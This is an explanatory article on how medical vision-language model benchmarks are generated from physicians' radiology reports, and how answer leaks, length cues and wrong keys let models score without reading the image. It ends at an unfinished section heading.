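# Testing vision-language models on medical images with questions generated from physicians' reports

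## What these tests are meant to measure

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include chatbots that accept photographs and models trained specially on medical scans. The usual way to measure how well such a model reads X-rays or CT scans is to test it on a set of questions about images, each with a reference answer. For many recent tests, the makers give a physician's report on a scan to a language model, called the generator, which writes the questions and answers. Questions written this way are called report-derived questions.

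### What the model receives and returns

Google's MedGemma is a typical medical example. Its smaller version accepts text, images or both and returns text, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). In models of this kind, an image encoder converts the picture into tokens, the numerical units that a language model also uses to represent words. The language model then processes these tokens together with those of the question. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* calls this a single-stream design. Dual-stream models encode image and text separately and combine the results later.

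A chest X-ray is a flat image, but a CT or MRI study is a volume made of many cross-sections, and the encoder in MedGemma 1.5 handles only flat color images. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google's developers therefore cut each volume into slices and gave the model at most 85, evenly spaced if the study had more. They capped the number because of memory, as 85 slices take up 21,760 tokens. Some testers send a single slice. As a result, the model may receive much less of the scan than the radiologist saw. It may also receive information beyond the images, since Google's developers put the stated reason for the scan into the prompt.

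Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined it for everyday photographs and cartoon scenes, in two forms that medical tests later adopted. In the free-text form, the model writes its own answer, and a person, a matching rule or a second language model (a judge model) must decide whether it agrees with the reference answer. In the multiple-choice form, the model picks an answer from a list, which makes marking trivial.

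Agrawal and colleagues worried that people could answer some questions without looking at the image, so they told their question writers to ask only questions that required the image to answer. For the multiple-choice version, they had other people answer the questions without seeing the image and included those guesses as wrong options.

### The radiology report

A radiologist, a physician who specializes in interpreting images, writes the report for the physician who ordered the scan. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* reserves interpretation for physicians, including those in training, and describes the final report as the definitive record of the examination's results. It also states that the ordering physician should send the patient's signs and symptoms with the request, and suggests adding a specific question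 for the radiologist to answer.

Headings vary between hospitals, and some reports omit sections. The example below is a chest X-ray report from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 reports from one American hospital. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the report.

| Part | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
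| Indication (here headed "History") | The reason for the scan and the relevant medical background | Breathlessness; history of lung cancer |
| Comparison | Earlier scans that the radiologist consulted | A CT of the torso and a chest X-ray |
| Findings | The radiologist's observations | Innumerable nodules in both lungs; no new consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax; a raised right diaphragm, "again noted" |
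| Impression | The conclusion: a diagnosis or a list of candidates, sometimes with advice on follow-up | Innumerable lung metastases; possible mild vascular congestion; low lung volumes |

(Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air around the lung.)

Some of this could not have come from the X-ray alone. "Again noted" and "no new" are comparisons with older scans, and the step from nodules to metastases is easier for a reader who knows that the patient has had lung cancer. Using such context is normal practice and good for the patient. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (Truhn, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) describes how 134 radiologists at the University Hospital Aachen reported on 215,381 bedside chest X-rays with earlier scans, laboratory values and functional test results at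 hand. Truhn and colleagues argue, surely correctly, that this context makes the radiologists' judgments better informed. It also creates a difficulty for test makers, because the answer on file may rest on information that the model never receives. Each Aachen image also had only one reporting radiologist, so there is no second opinion on file to check the answer against.

Reports also leave things out. Radiologists have little reason to list everything visible, because they write for busy colleagues who want a clinical question answered. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026), a French survey of 1,253 physicians, 81% said they always read the conclusion, but only 38% said they always read the findings. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compared six sets of reporting guidelines and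 found that only three recommended reporting normal findings. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist reviewed 40 chest X-rays and their reports and found pleural effusions, enlarged hearts and surgical wires that were visible on the images but not explicitly documented. The reports described many of the lung findings only as "stable findings". When a report doesn't mention a finding, that is therefore weak evidence that the image doesn't show it.

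Radiologists also hedge, as with the "possible" congestion in the example. Truhn and colleagues cite an estimate that 55% of chest imaging examinations include at least one expression of uncertainty. A multiple-choice question needs a definite answer, so whoever writes it has to decide whether the finding is present.

### The parts of a question

In a multiple-choice question, the stem is the question text, including any background on the patient. The key is the answer marked correct, and the distractors are the wrong options. A generator might use the example report to produce the stem "Which abnormality is present in both lungs?", with the key "nodules" and the distractors "pneumothorax", "consolidation" and "pleural effusion".

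In its guide for question writers, the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) suggests checking that a test-taker should usually be able to answer a question with the options covered. This check can be extended to questions about images. A test-taker should be able to answer from the stem and image alone, but not from the stem and options alone.

A score means little until one knows what guessing would earn. The chance level of a test is the mean of 1/k over all its questions, where k is the number of options in each:

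chance level = (1/N) × (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/k_N)

Here N is the number of questions. A test of 50 yes/no questions and 50 four-option questions has a chance level of (50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.25) / 100, or 37.5%. The chance level changes with the mix of question types. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports chance levels from 25% to 46.5% for different groups of questions in one benchmark of cancer scans. A score of 50% is therefore twice the chance level in one group and only 3.5 percentage points above it in another.

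The formula assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often. If "no" is the correct answer to 80% of a set of yes/no questions, a model that always answers "no" scores 80%, compared with a chance level of 50%.

### What a score is meant to show

According to NBME, the purpose of any assessment is to infer from performance on its questions how well the test-taker would do in the larger domain they were drawn from. For medical images, the intended inference is roughly that a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly can read images of this kind and will do about as well on similar scans outside the test. "Read" here means getting the answer from what is visible in the image.

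In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply construct validity, a concept from psychology, to AI. They define it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language model benchmarks from all fields, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

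A correct answer alone does not show that the model read the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sample question from its benchmark, taken from the Polish specialist examination for physicians. The candidate sees a head CT taken after an injury and must find the false statement about the condition shown. Four of the five options describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane: the artery that usually ruptures, the typical course of symptoms, the place where blood collects, and the lens-like shape on the scan. The fifth attributes the condition to torn bridging veins, which cause bleeding beneath that membrane instead. Pokrywka and colleagues present the question as one that combines visual evidence with medical knowledge, but a candidate who knows the textbook can identify the false statement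 without looking at the scan, because the other four all describe the same condition. The radiology educators' *'Bare bones' multiple choice question item writing guide* bars negatively worded questions of this type.

The example is not unusual. Each question in the Polish set has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, but the models that Pokrywka and colleagues tested scored higher than that when given only the answer options. The models also drew more useful information from the question text than from the image, and did worse on questions that depend mainly on the image. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, though newer models have since been released. Physicians and dentists had taken these questions as a national examination, so questions don't have to be generated automatically to have this weakness. A model can reach a correct answer by using the image, by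 applying medical knowledge to the text, because the question was in its training data, or by luck, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

### From hand-written to generated questions

Early medical question sets were small because clinicians wrote them. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) presents the best known, VQA-RAD, which has 3,515 questions about 315 images, each from a different patient. Lau and colleagues told the fifteen clinical trainees who wrote the questions to ask what they would naturally ask a colleague. Each question had to be answerable from the image alone and have only one correct answer. Lau and colleagues also kept the yes-or-no answers to the free-form questions balanced, with 405 "yes" and 406 "no".

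This much care limits a test's size. The VQA-RAD test portion has 451 questions, about a third of them paraphrases of the others. Even if all 451 were independent, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, too wide to separate two models a few points apart. Lau and colleagues put the specialists' contribution at 60 hours, or roughly a minute per question. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce the 696,000 questions of *ReXVQA*, a chest X-ray benchmark. At the specialists' pace, those questions would have taken nearly 12,000 hours.

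Automation began before today's language models. In 2018 the organizers of ImageCLEF, a research competition, released a radiology set with questions generated automatically from the captions of published figures. Lau and colleagues found many of these questions so artificial that a human reader could not understand them. Templates gave more control, because a program only fills the blanks in a fixed sentence, such as "Is there ___ in the ___?", from a list of findings. Pal and colleagues count 377,000 questions in MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a largely template-made set derived from radiology reports, and object that rigid templates miss the flexible reasoning of real radiology. VQA-RAD offers some evidence that templates also make questions repetitive. Its trainees wrote questions both freely and from templates, and 87% of the free questions had a distinct wording, compared with 49% of the template ones.

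Building a large set of questions no longer requires a language model or a report. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) built 7.5 million question-answer pairs for CT and MRI from experts' annotations of the images. Every hospital has reports, but most have no such annotations. A report already contains a physician's reading of the scan, so a generator can turn it into varied questions without further expert work on each one. A hospital can also do this with its own private records, which appeals to test makers because questions built from web pages and journal articles may already be in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Bean and colleagues found language-model-written material in 31% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

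The method saves labor because nobody looks at each image while writing the question, but this can let through three kinds of fault. An answer leak is wording in the stem or options that reveals the key (the answer marked correct) without the image, as when a stem mentions "the patient's metastatic nodules" and then asks what the lungs contain. A shortcut is any way to pick the key more often than chance without using the image. Leaks provide one, and so does a stated history of lung cancer, which makes "metastases" a likely answer. A wrong key is one that the image does not support. The example report excludes only a *new* pleural effusion, so if a generator turned this into "no pleural effusion", the test could penalize a model for reporting an old one.

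## How a report is turned into questions

Each step between a radiologist's report and a finished question can lose information or add material that was not in the report. Two question sets show how this happens: ReXVQA, the large chest X-ray set, and a set of questions about cancer scans from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). For both, the generator received the report but not the image.

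### ReXVQA

The reports behind ReXVQA come from a collection of chest X-ray studies (examinations that may each include several images) that Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) describe in *ReXGradient-160K*. Before anyone made questions from the reports, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort each one into indication, comparison, findings and impression, and they removed cases with missing sections. The resulting findings sections average about 32 tokens, or roughly 20 to 25 words, and the impressions about 11 tokens.

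Zhang and colleagues also shrank the images to 25% of their original dimensions before releasing them. A model tested on the public images therefore gets much less detail than the radiologist had, and a faint finding described in the report may no longer be visible in the image.

Pal and colleagues then used GPT-4o again to turn each report into bullet points covering both normal and abnormal findings. They used a separate prompt to turn the bullet points into questions, each with four options, an answer key and a written explanation. They state that the bullet points preserve all critical information, but they report no measurement of this.

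Two related projects suggest that language models omit findings from reports more often than they invent them. *MMRad-22K* (2026), a chest X-ray dataset, used a language model to reformulate report text, and its rough error breakdown shows about twice as many omissions as unsupported statements. For *CliQ-RRG* (2026), experts reviewed 500 question-answer pairs generated from MIMIC-CXR and found fault with 33, mostly over wording. Six had a missing finding and two had an invented one. Omissions do the most harm in questions about absent findings, because a finding missing from the bullet points looks the same as one the patient doesn't have.

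Writing the answer options adds material that isn't in the report. The published version of ReXVQA has 694,841 questions, or about four questions and 16 options per study. A findings section of 25 words can rarely supply that many options, so GPT-4o had to draw many of the distractors from general medical knowledge. The report may not indicate whether such a distractor is true of the patient.

Pal and colleagues revised their prompts through twelve major versions so that the questions would test interpretation rather than recall and have suitable distractors. After each round, radiologists judged sample questions on quality, clinical accuracy and educational value. The radiologists therefore influenced every question, although they saw very few of them.

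Each question then had to pass seven checks. Four are structural:

- the question has all the required fields
- each field holds the right type of data
- the options are properly formatted and the explanation is long enough
- no field is empty

Three concern content:

- the question tests radiology knowledge that an internet search would not easily supply
- it requires interpretation rather than recall
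- the answer and explanation agree with clinical guidelines

Pal and colleagues write the rule as a logical "and", where each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

V(Q) = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ v₃ ∧ v₄ ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃

A question is removed if it fails any of the seven checks. None of the checks compares the answer key with the patient's report or image, so an answer can agree with every guideline on pneumonia even if the patient doesn't have pneumonia. Pal and colleagues don't specify whether a person or a language model applies the content checks.

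Further filters removed questions that were too easy, too similar to another question or likely to identify a patient. GPT-4o gave the initial difficulty ratings, again without seeing the image, so it could rate a simply worded question about a barely visible nodule as easy. To find near-duplicates, Pal and colleagues converted the questions into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and removed any question whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9.

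The last step was human review of a sample of the questions. The preprint describes a review of 100 questions in every 1,000, which would have come to almost 70,000. In the published version, Pal and colleagues report a total of 520, less than 0.1% of the set. Reviewers found faults such as questions with more than one correct answer, so Pal and colleagues revised the prompts and cross-checked questions against the original reports.

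The table gives the final mix of questions, adding together the training, validation and test portions.

| Type | What the question asks | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Which finding is absent | 254,837 | 36.7% |
| Presence | Which finding is present | 250,108 | 36.0% |
| Differential diagnosis | Which disease could explain the findings | 144,837 | 20.8% |
| Location and distribution | Where a finding is | 41,981 | 6.0% |
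| Geometric information | Size or another measurement | 3,078 | 0.4% |

Pal and colleagues say they gave priority to fundamental skills after consulting radiologists. The mix also suits the source material, since a short chest X-ray report consists mostly of statements that something is or isn't there. With this mix, the overall score barely reflects how well a model measures, because a model that got every geometric question wrong would lose less than half a percentage point.

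Pal and colleagues deliberately withheld the images from GPT-4o because vision-language models are known to sometimes describe things that are not in a picture. This is a reasonable choice, since GPT-4o can't misread an image it doesn't receive. However, it also can't check whether a reported finding is visible, or whether the image shows a finding that the report omits.

### The UCSF cancer benchmark

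*An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2026 version of the UCSF benchmark, which has 33,870 questions about 2,509 cases, divided among liver CT, liver MRI, lung CT and brain MRI. Every patient has confirmed cancer, so the questions are mainly about the features and extent of the disease rather than whether anything is wrong. The reports are private to limit contamination.

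Liu and colleagues published an earlier version in June with about 43,000 questions. The brain set has since shrunk from 11,830 to 4,369 questions, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The benchmark contains 14,449 schema-driven questions and 19,421 report-derived ones. A schema-driven question is filled in from a fixed list of findings that clinicians approved, with values extracted from the report. Liu and colleagues make these questions as follows:

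1. They derive a list of relevant visual features (the schema) from a sample of reports. They base it on established reporting frameworks: LI-RADS for the liver, Lung-RADS for the lungs, and for the brain an in-house schema aligned with RANO, a set of criteria for judging how brain tumors respond to treatment.
2. Clinicians review the schema to make sure that a reader could assess each feature from the image.
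3. The pipeline fills in the schema for each patient from the text of the report.
4. Features with two possible values become yes/no questions. Features with more values become questions with three to five options, and the distractors are values taken from across the whole dataset.

The two papers differ on the third step. In June, Liu and colleagues wrote that a language model fills in the values. In September, they described the step as deterministic, meaning that the same text always gives the same value, and said it makes only limited use of a language model. The difference matters because a language model can misread a negation or drop a "possible", and the clinicians approve the schema but not each patient's values.

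This method loses anything the schema has no field for, which may include the most unusual thing about a scan. It also forces hedged findings into fixed values. But the wording stays the same from patient to patient, and there is no risk of a language model writing distractors that differ in style from the correct answer. The questions are often very simple. About 92% of the schema-driven brain questions are yes/no, so random guessing would score 48% on that group.

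For the report-derived questions, a language model receives the report's findings and impression sections, with instructions to cover three levels: perception (recognizing or locating a finding), characterization (describing or grading it) and diagnosis (combining findings into a conclusion). The model writes two to five answer options per question, usually four. The pipeline then checks the format and discards any question whose marked answer the report does not explicitly support.

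The support check should catch answers that the generator invented. The ReXVQA pipeline had no such check at first. The check covers only the key, so it does not establish that the distractors are false, that the stem keeps the answer hidden or that the finding is visible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't fully remove what they call authoring bias, the traces that a language model's writing habits leave in its questions. People take part only to approve the schema and the question templates, and no radiologist checked the individual keys.

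The scans also lose detail before they reach the model being tested. According to the September paper, Liu and colleagues took 144 evenly spaced slices from each scan sequence and tiled them into one picture as a 12 × 12 grid. They limited the picture to 1,536 pixels on its longest side, so each slice is at most about 128 × 128 pixels. A CT slice is normally 512 × 512, so about one-sixteenth of its pixels remain.

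The June paper describes a single representative slice instead. For the five models in both papers, 18 of the 20 accuracies on liver scans match to three decimal places, which suggests that only the description changed, not the input. With either kind of input, the report can fully support an answer key about a small lesion that doesn't appear in the image given to the model.

### Adding a second model as a checker

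Other teams have a language model test the questions once they are written. In *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model maps each report onto a schema that lists findings, diagnoses and 15 attributes, such as location and severity. Radiologists helped design the schema, and templates turn the resulting entries into questions. The team built the questions mainly to grade machine-written reports, but also put them directly to vision-language models.

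Shi and colleagues then give the questions to another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, without the report, and remove those it answers correctly. Next they give it the remaining questions with the report, and remove those it tends to get wrong. This leaves about 660,000 questions for 6,857 reports, nearly 100 per report.

Having Qwen3.5-27B attempt each question without the report can catch questions that give away their answers, which the UCSF support check does not detect. The filter discards some sound questions, because a model guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time. It may also keep questions with clues that Qwen3.5-27B missed but a stronger model could find.

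Shi and colleagues also create questions about findings that the report doesn't mention, and treat these findings as absent. This is fair for testing whether a machine-written report matches the original, but riskier when a model answers from the image, because an unmentioned finding may still be visible there.

A generator can also receive the image. MedVLSynther, the pipeline Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, starts with figures from medical journals instead of hospital reports, and makes questions for training models rather than testing them. One vision-language model receives the figure, its caption and the passages that refer to it, and writes a question with five options. A second model, the verifier, receives the same material and the question.

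The verifier first applies seven pass/fail criteria:

- the stem makes sense on its own
- it adds no unsupported clinical facts
- it does not give away the diagnosis
- only one option is correct
- the options are all of the same kind
- the medicine is right
- the text matches the image

The verifier then awards points for qualities such as plausible distractors and options of similar length, and subtracts points for errors. The quality score is the total divided by the maximum possible, and Huang and colleagues accept a question only if it scores at least 0.967. In practice, a question needs full marks, because the six qualities listed in the prompt are worth at most 17 points together and losing one point would lower the score to 16/17, or 0.94.

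Huang and colleagues started with 23,788 figures and ended with 13,087 questions. The pass/fail criteria removed only about 3% of the questions that the verifier could grade, while the quality score removed 43% of the rest. Most rejected questions therefore failed on style and construction, not because the verifier found a medical error or a mismatch with the image.

Five specialists judged 14 of 15 accepted questions usable, but with so small a sample the true share could be as low as about 68%. They also agreed with all seven rejections that they reviewed on medical grounds. The verifier did worse on unsupported facts. In three of the four such rejections that Huang and colleagues examined themselves, the verifier had wrongly flagged a patient's age, sex or history that was in the source text.

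This verifier can catch errors that a text-only check can't, such as a stem that describes something missing from the image. But it is a vision-language model, the kind of model that medical image tests are meant to evaluate, and it can misread the image too. The caption may also bias its output.

Alternatively, a radiologist can write each reference answer while looking at the X-ray. *Visual Question Answer evaluation dataset for MIMIC CXR* (Kiraly, Kohlberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a set made this way, whose test portion has 224 questions on 48 cases.

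### One report, five questions

The following chest X-ray report is invented, as are the five questions based on it. They show what can get through these pipelines.

> **Indication:** Fever and cough.
>
> **Comparison:** Chest X-ray from three weeks earlier.
>
> **Findings:** Patchy consolidation in the right lower lobe, with air-filled airways visible inside it. Small left pleural effusion, smaller than before. The lungs are otherwise clear. No pneumothorax.
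>
> **Impression:** Right lower lobe consolidation, likely pneumonia. Decreasing left pleural effusion.

| Item | Stem | Options | Key or reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A patient with fever has a consolidation in the right lower lobe. What is the most likely diagnosis? | Pulmonary embolism; pneumonia; lung metastases; emphysema | Pneumonia |
| B | How has the left pleural effusion changed since the previous X-ray? | Larger; unchanged; smaller; completely gone | Smaller |
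| C | Which of these findings is absent? | Consolidation; enlarged heart; rib fracture; pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
| D | Which option best describes the right lung? | Normal; completely collapsed; patchy consolidation in the lower lobe with air-filled airways visible inside it; widespread scarring | Patchy consolidation in the lower lobe with air-filled airways visible inside it |
| E | What is the main abnormality on this X-ray, and what is its most likely cause? | None (free text) | Consolidation in the right lower lobe, likely pneumonia |

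The report supports all five answers, so all five items would pass a check like the one in the UCSF pipeline.

Item A can be answered without the X-ray, because its stem supplies both the symptom and the finding. The fever comes from the indication, so a generator given only the findings and impression, as at UCSF, would not have included it, though it could still have put the consolidation in the stem. Huang and colleagues' rule against giving away the diagnosis might not exclude the item, since the stem never uses the word "pneumonia". Shi and colleagues' filter probably would, because a language model could easily answer the question without the report.

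Item B requires a comparison with an earlier film that the model being tested doesn't receive. Pal and colleagues found such questions in ReXVQA and added steps to remove them.

In item C, the radiologist ruled out a pneumothorax but didn't mention the heart or the ribs. If the patient's heart is of normal size and the ribs are intact, three of the four options are correct, but only one is marked correct in the answer key. The item has a single correct answer only if the patient has both an enlarged heart and a broken rib, and the radiologist mentioned neither.

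Item D is medically sound, and the report supports the claim that the other options are false. But the correct answer is far longer and more detailed than the wrong ones, so a test-taker who always picks the longest option would get it right. Huang and colleagues' verifier should deduct points for this.

Item E has no options that could hint at the correct answer, but its answers are harder to mark. A model might write "right basal pneumonia", or "airspace opacity at the right base, infection or aspiration". A marker would have to decide whether each matches the reference answer, and whether a model that leaves out "likely" has made a mistake.

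Suppose the X-ray shows a small pneumothorax that the radiologist missed. The key to item C is wrong, but the item still matches the report's "no pneumothorax", so it passes every check that relies on the report. A model that correctly detects the pneumothorax loses the point. To find the error, a radiologist or a model that reads X-rays reliably would have to look at the image itself.

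## How the wording of a question gives away its answer

Items A and D, written from the invented report, both have correct keys, but a test-taker can answer either without the X-ray. The stem gives away the answer to item A, and the options give away the answer to item D.

### Cues in the stem and the options

The stem of item A states the consolidation, which is the part of the task that requires the image. If the stem mentioned only the fever, a model would have to find the consolidation itself, though the fever would still favor pneumonia, the only infection among the options. Deleting the fever as well would remove that hint, but it would make the question less like clinical practice, where physicians normally send the patient's symptoms with the request for a scan. The fever belongs in the stem if the test is meant to measure diagnosis with all the usual information, but not if it is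 meant to measure image reading alone.

In item D, the key stands out both for its length and because it is the only option that names a part of the lung. The word "completely" makes the distractor "completely collapsed" easy to dismiss, because a single patch of air-filled lung would make it false. Words such as "always", "never" and "only" have the same effect.

The correct answer can easily end up more detailed and qualified than the distractors, because the question writer has to make it defensible, while a distractor only has to be wrong. Working from a report probably widens this gap, because the generator can copy the correct answer from a radiologist's sentence but has to invent the distractors.

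One repair would be to change the options to "no abnormality in the lower lobe", "collapse of the lower lobe", "consolidation of the lower lobe" and "scarring of the lower lobe". None of these stands out much by its form. But all four now name the lower lobe, so the question no longer tests whether a model can locate the problem.

Examiners have cataloged many flaws of this kind. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens, starting from a 2002 review of item-writing guidelines by Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez. The table shows four more, with invented examples.

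| Flaw | Example | How it helps a test-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | The stem mentions "patchy shadowing" and the key is "patchy consolidation" | The key is the option that echoes the stem |
| Grammar | The stem ends in "shows an" and only one option starts with a vowel | Only the key completes the sentence |
| Mixed categories | The stem asks for a diagnosis and the options are "pneumonia", "chest tube", "left lung" and "CT scan" | Only one option is a diagnosis |
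| Opposites | Two of the four options are "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" | One of the two must be true, so the other options are probably wrong |

A real question from MedThinkVQA, one of the sets that Wang and colleagues examined, has a similar problem. The stem describes a 14-year-old girl with pain in the lower left of her abdomen. The key is "isolated torsion of the left fallopian tube", and one distractor is "acute appendicitis (for right-sided disease)". Anyone who has read the stem can rule out that distractor from the words in parentheses, and the key repeats the word "left". MedThinkVQA draws on Eurorad, a library of radiology teaching cases (*Medical thinking with multiple images*, 2026), and the parenthesis looks like a note left over from the original case. Questions generated from hospital reports could contain similar traces of their source.

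### The MedQA-MM audit

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of six sets totaling 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The sets come from examinations and journals rather than hospital reports. They are quiz series from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the question bank AMBOSS, MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM, and the health and medicine part of MMMU, a general benchmark.

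Wang and colleagues ran each question with different parts missing. The table gives the average for 13 configurations of openly available models from Google's MedGemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. A model run with its reasoning mode on and off counts as two configurations.

| What the model received | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question text and options | 62.63% |
| Question text and options | 53.96% |
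| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Chance level | 22.13% |

Removing the image lowered the models' accuracy by less than 9 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the audit though no longer OpenAI's newest, fell from 73.3% to 61.6%. Examination questions often describe symptoms and test results in enough detail that a good physician could make many of the diagnoses without the image, so bad wording doesn't explain all of the remaining accuracy.

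The options-only result better shows how much the options give away the answer, because the model receives no information about the patient. The models scored 7.6 points above chance on average. Some of that may come from knowing which diagnoses are common or from having seen the questions in training. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to guess from the options scored higher, at 38.12%, by learning patterns across many questions.

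### Editing one cue at a time

Wang and colleagues tested whether particular cues affect the answers by making matched repairs, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote a question to remove one suspected cue while keeping the image, the correct answer and the medical content the same. Then 17 model configurations answered the original and the edited version 20 times each. If the models had been using the cue, their accuracy should be lower on the edited version.

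| Cue in the original question | Pairs | Change in accuracy | Change in choice of edited distractors | Change in choice of other distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is the longest option | 306 | −6.58 points | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Only the key has a location phrase or similar wording | 101 | −4.77 points | +2.63 (46 pairs) | −0.69 (46 pairs) |
| A distractor has absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 points | +4.07 | −1.46 |

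The length edits did not change the correct answer but made at least one distractor five or more characters longer than it. In item D, for example, "widespread scarring" might become "widespread scarring that extends through the upper, middle and lower lobes of the right lung". A test-taker who picks the longest option now gets the question wrong, so the 6.58-point fall reflects both the removal of the length cue and the errors caused by still following it. Making the options equally long would probably have lowered the models' scores less.

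After the edits, the models chose the lengthened distractors more often and the untouched ones less often (last two columns). This helps to rule out the explanation that the edits simply made the questions harder, which should have spread the extra wrong answers across all the distractors.

The extra words may still have made the lengthened distractors more convincing. Wang and colleagues reversed the experiment to check this. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shorten the key without changing anything else, then gave the models only the options. The models chose the key 6.79 points less often. In the 71 cases where the key was no longer the longest option, the models chose the longest distractor 4.82 points more often, although its wording had not changed. This is good evidence that length itself makes these models more likely to choose an option.

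The evidence on absolute wording is weaker. GPT-5.4 was allowed to replace an absolute claim with a different wrong claim, so some edited distractors may have attracted more answers because they were more medically plausible. Replacing an easily dismissed distractor is a legitimate way to improve a question, but accuracy then falls partly because the question is medically harder, not only because a verbal cue is gone.

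The location result needs the most caution. Only 12 of the 101 questions involved a real anatomical relation. In most of the others, the correct answer had distinctive prepositional wording, such as "on urinalysis". The edits changed more than the distractors in 55 of the pairs, so the table gives the changes in choice for only the other 46. Wang and colleagues still found a shift toward the edited distractors after also excluding edits that had created a new longest option, but its size is very uncertain because only 39 pairs remained.

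Medical reviewers checked a sample of 150 edited questions from the three groups. They judged 142 valid, had minor concerns about eight and rejected none.

The length edits lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score by 10.7 points and MedGemma 27B's by 9.3, but GPT-5.4's by only 1.8, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Stronger models may depend less on the form of the options, perhaps because they can answer more of the questions by other means. The results for the smaller models are therefore a poor guide to how much newer, stronger models gain from these cues.

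The experiment measured the 6.58-point effect only on questions in which the key was the longest option, so the figure does not apply to the six sets as a whole. Across those sets, the key is the single longest option in 21.6% of questions, close to the 22.1% expected by chance. A preference for long options also makes a model more likely to answer incorrectly when a distractor is the longest, and Wang and colleagues found that models chose long distractors more often as the difference in length grew. The preference raises the total score only if the keys in a set tend to be longer than the distractors. MedThinkVQA has this problem, with the key longest in 38.5% of questions, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

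These repairs mostly change the answer options and don't test leaks like the one in item A, where the stem states the finding. Wang and colleagues did edit 302 stems to remove or generalize patient details that the answer didn't require, such as occupation or housing. Average accuracy changed by less than 1.3 points in every model family. But those details are much weaker hints than a stated consolidation. Wang and colleagues also used their checks to assemble a subset of 1,000 questions with fewer leaks.

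### Measurements on questions made from reports

The MedQA-MM results apply to report-derived questions because a model that prefers long options will prefer them wherever they come from. But the audit didn't test report-derived questions, so it can't show how often a generator makes the correct option too long or puts the finding in the question.

Some direct measurements come from pathology, where physicians examine tissue on slides. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built CleanSlide, a set of 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides. Some questions came from three older sets, and the language model Qwen3-32B drew the content of most of the new ones from written pathology reports. Zhang and colleagues then looked for leaks, had Qwen3-32B rewrite the flagged questions, and applied the same checks to other pathology sets.

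| Set | Key is the single longest option | Stem flagged as leaking | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B without the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench | 49% | 28% | 67% |
| CleanSlide, after repairs | 25% | 8.5% | 41% |

If length gave nothing away, the correct answer would be the longest of four options about 25% of the time. In WSI-Bench it is the longest 49% of the time, so always picking the longest option would work much better than guessing there, but not in CleanSlide. Zhang and colleagues don't say how the WSI-Bench questions were written, so the 49% may not apply to questions generated from reports.

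One of their examples has the same flaw as item A. The original question asked for the grade of a lung tumor "showing moderate differentiation", and the correct answer was G2. Since G2 is the grade for moderately differentiated tumors, the question tested only knowledge of that definition. The repaired version asks for the grade of the tumor in the slide.

Another question resembles item D. Its original key was "Disorganized tissue architecture with prominent mucin pools and irregular acinar formations", which had 91 characters, while the longest distractor had 50. A language model shortened the key to "Mucin pools and irregular acini" and shortened the distractors too. This clearly reduced the length cue but did not remove it, because the new key, at 31 characters, is still the longest option by five characters.

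The figures for leaking stems are less reliable than those for length. Zhang and colleagues used a program that flags stems containing certain kinds of wording, such as tumor grades and phrases like "consistent with", or sharing at least two content words with the key. These rules can flag harmless stems. They would probably miss item A, because its stem shares no words with "pneumonia" and spotting the leak requires medical knowledge.

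Pathologists reviewed a sample of the CleanSlide questions that came from older sets. They found no stem that gave away the answer outright, and estimated that about 2% contained a partial hint. Yet Qwen3-32B answered 41% of all CleanSlide questions correctly without the slides, well above the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to legitimate medical knowledge and deliberately keep questions that can be answered this way.

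### Text and marks inside the image

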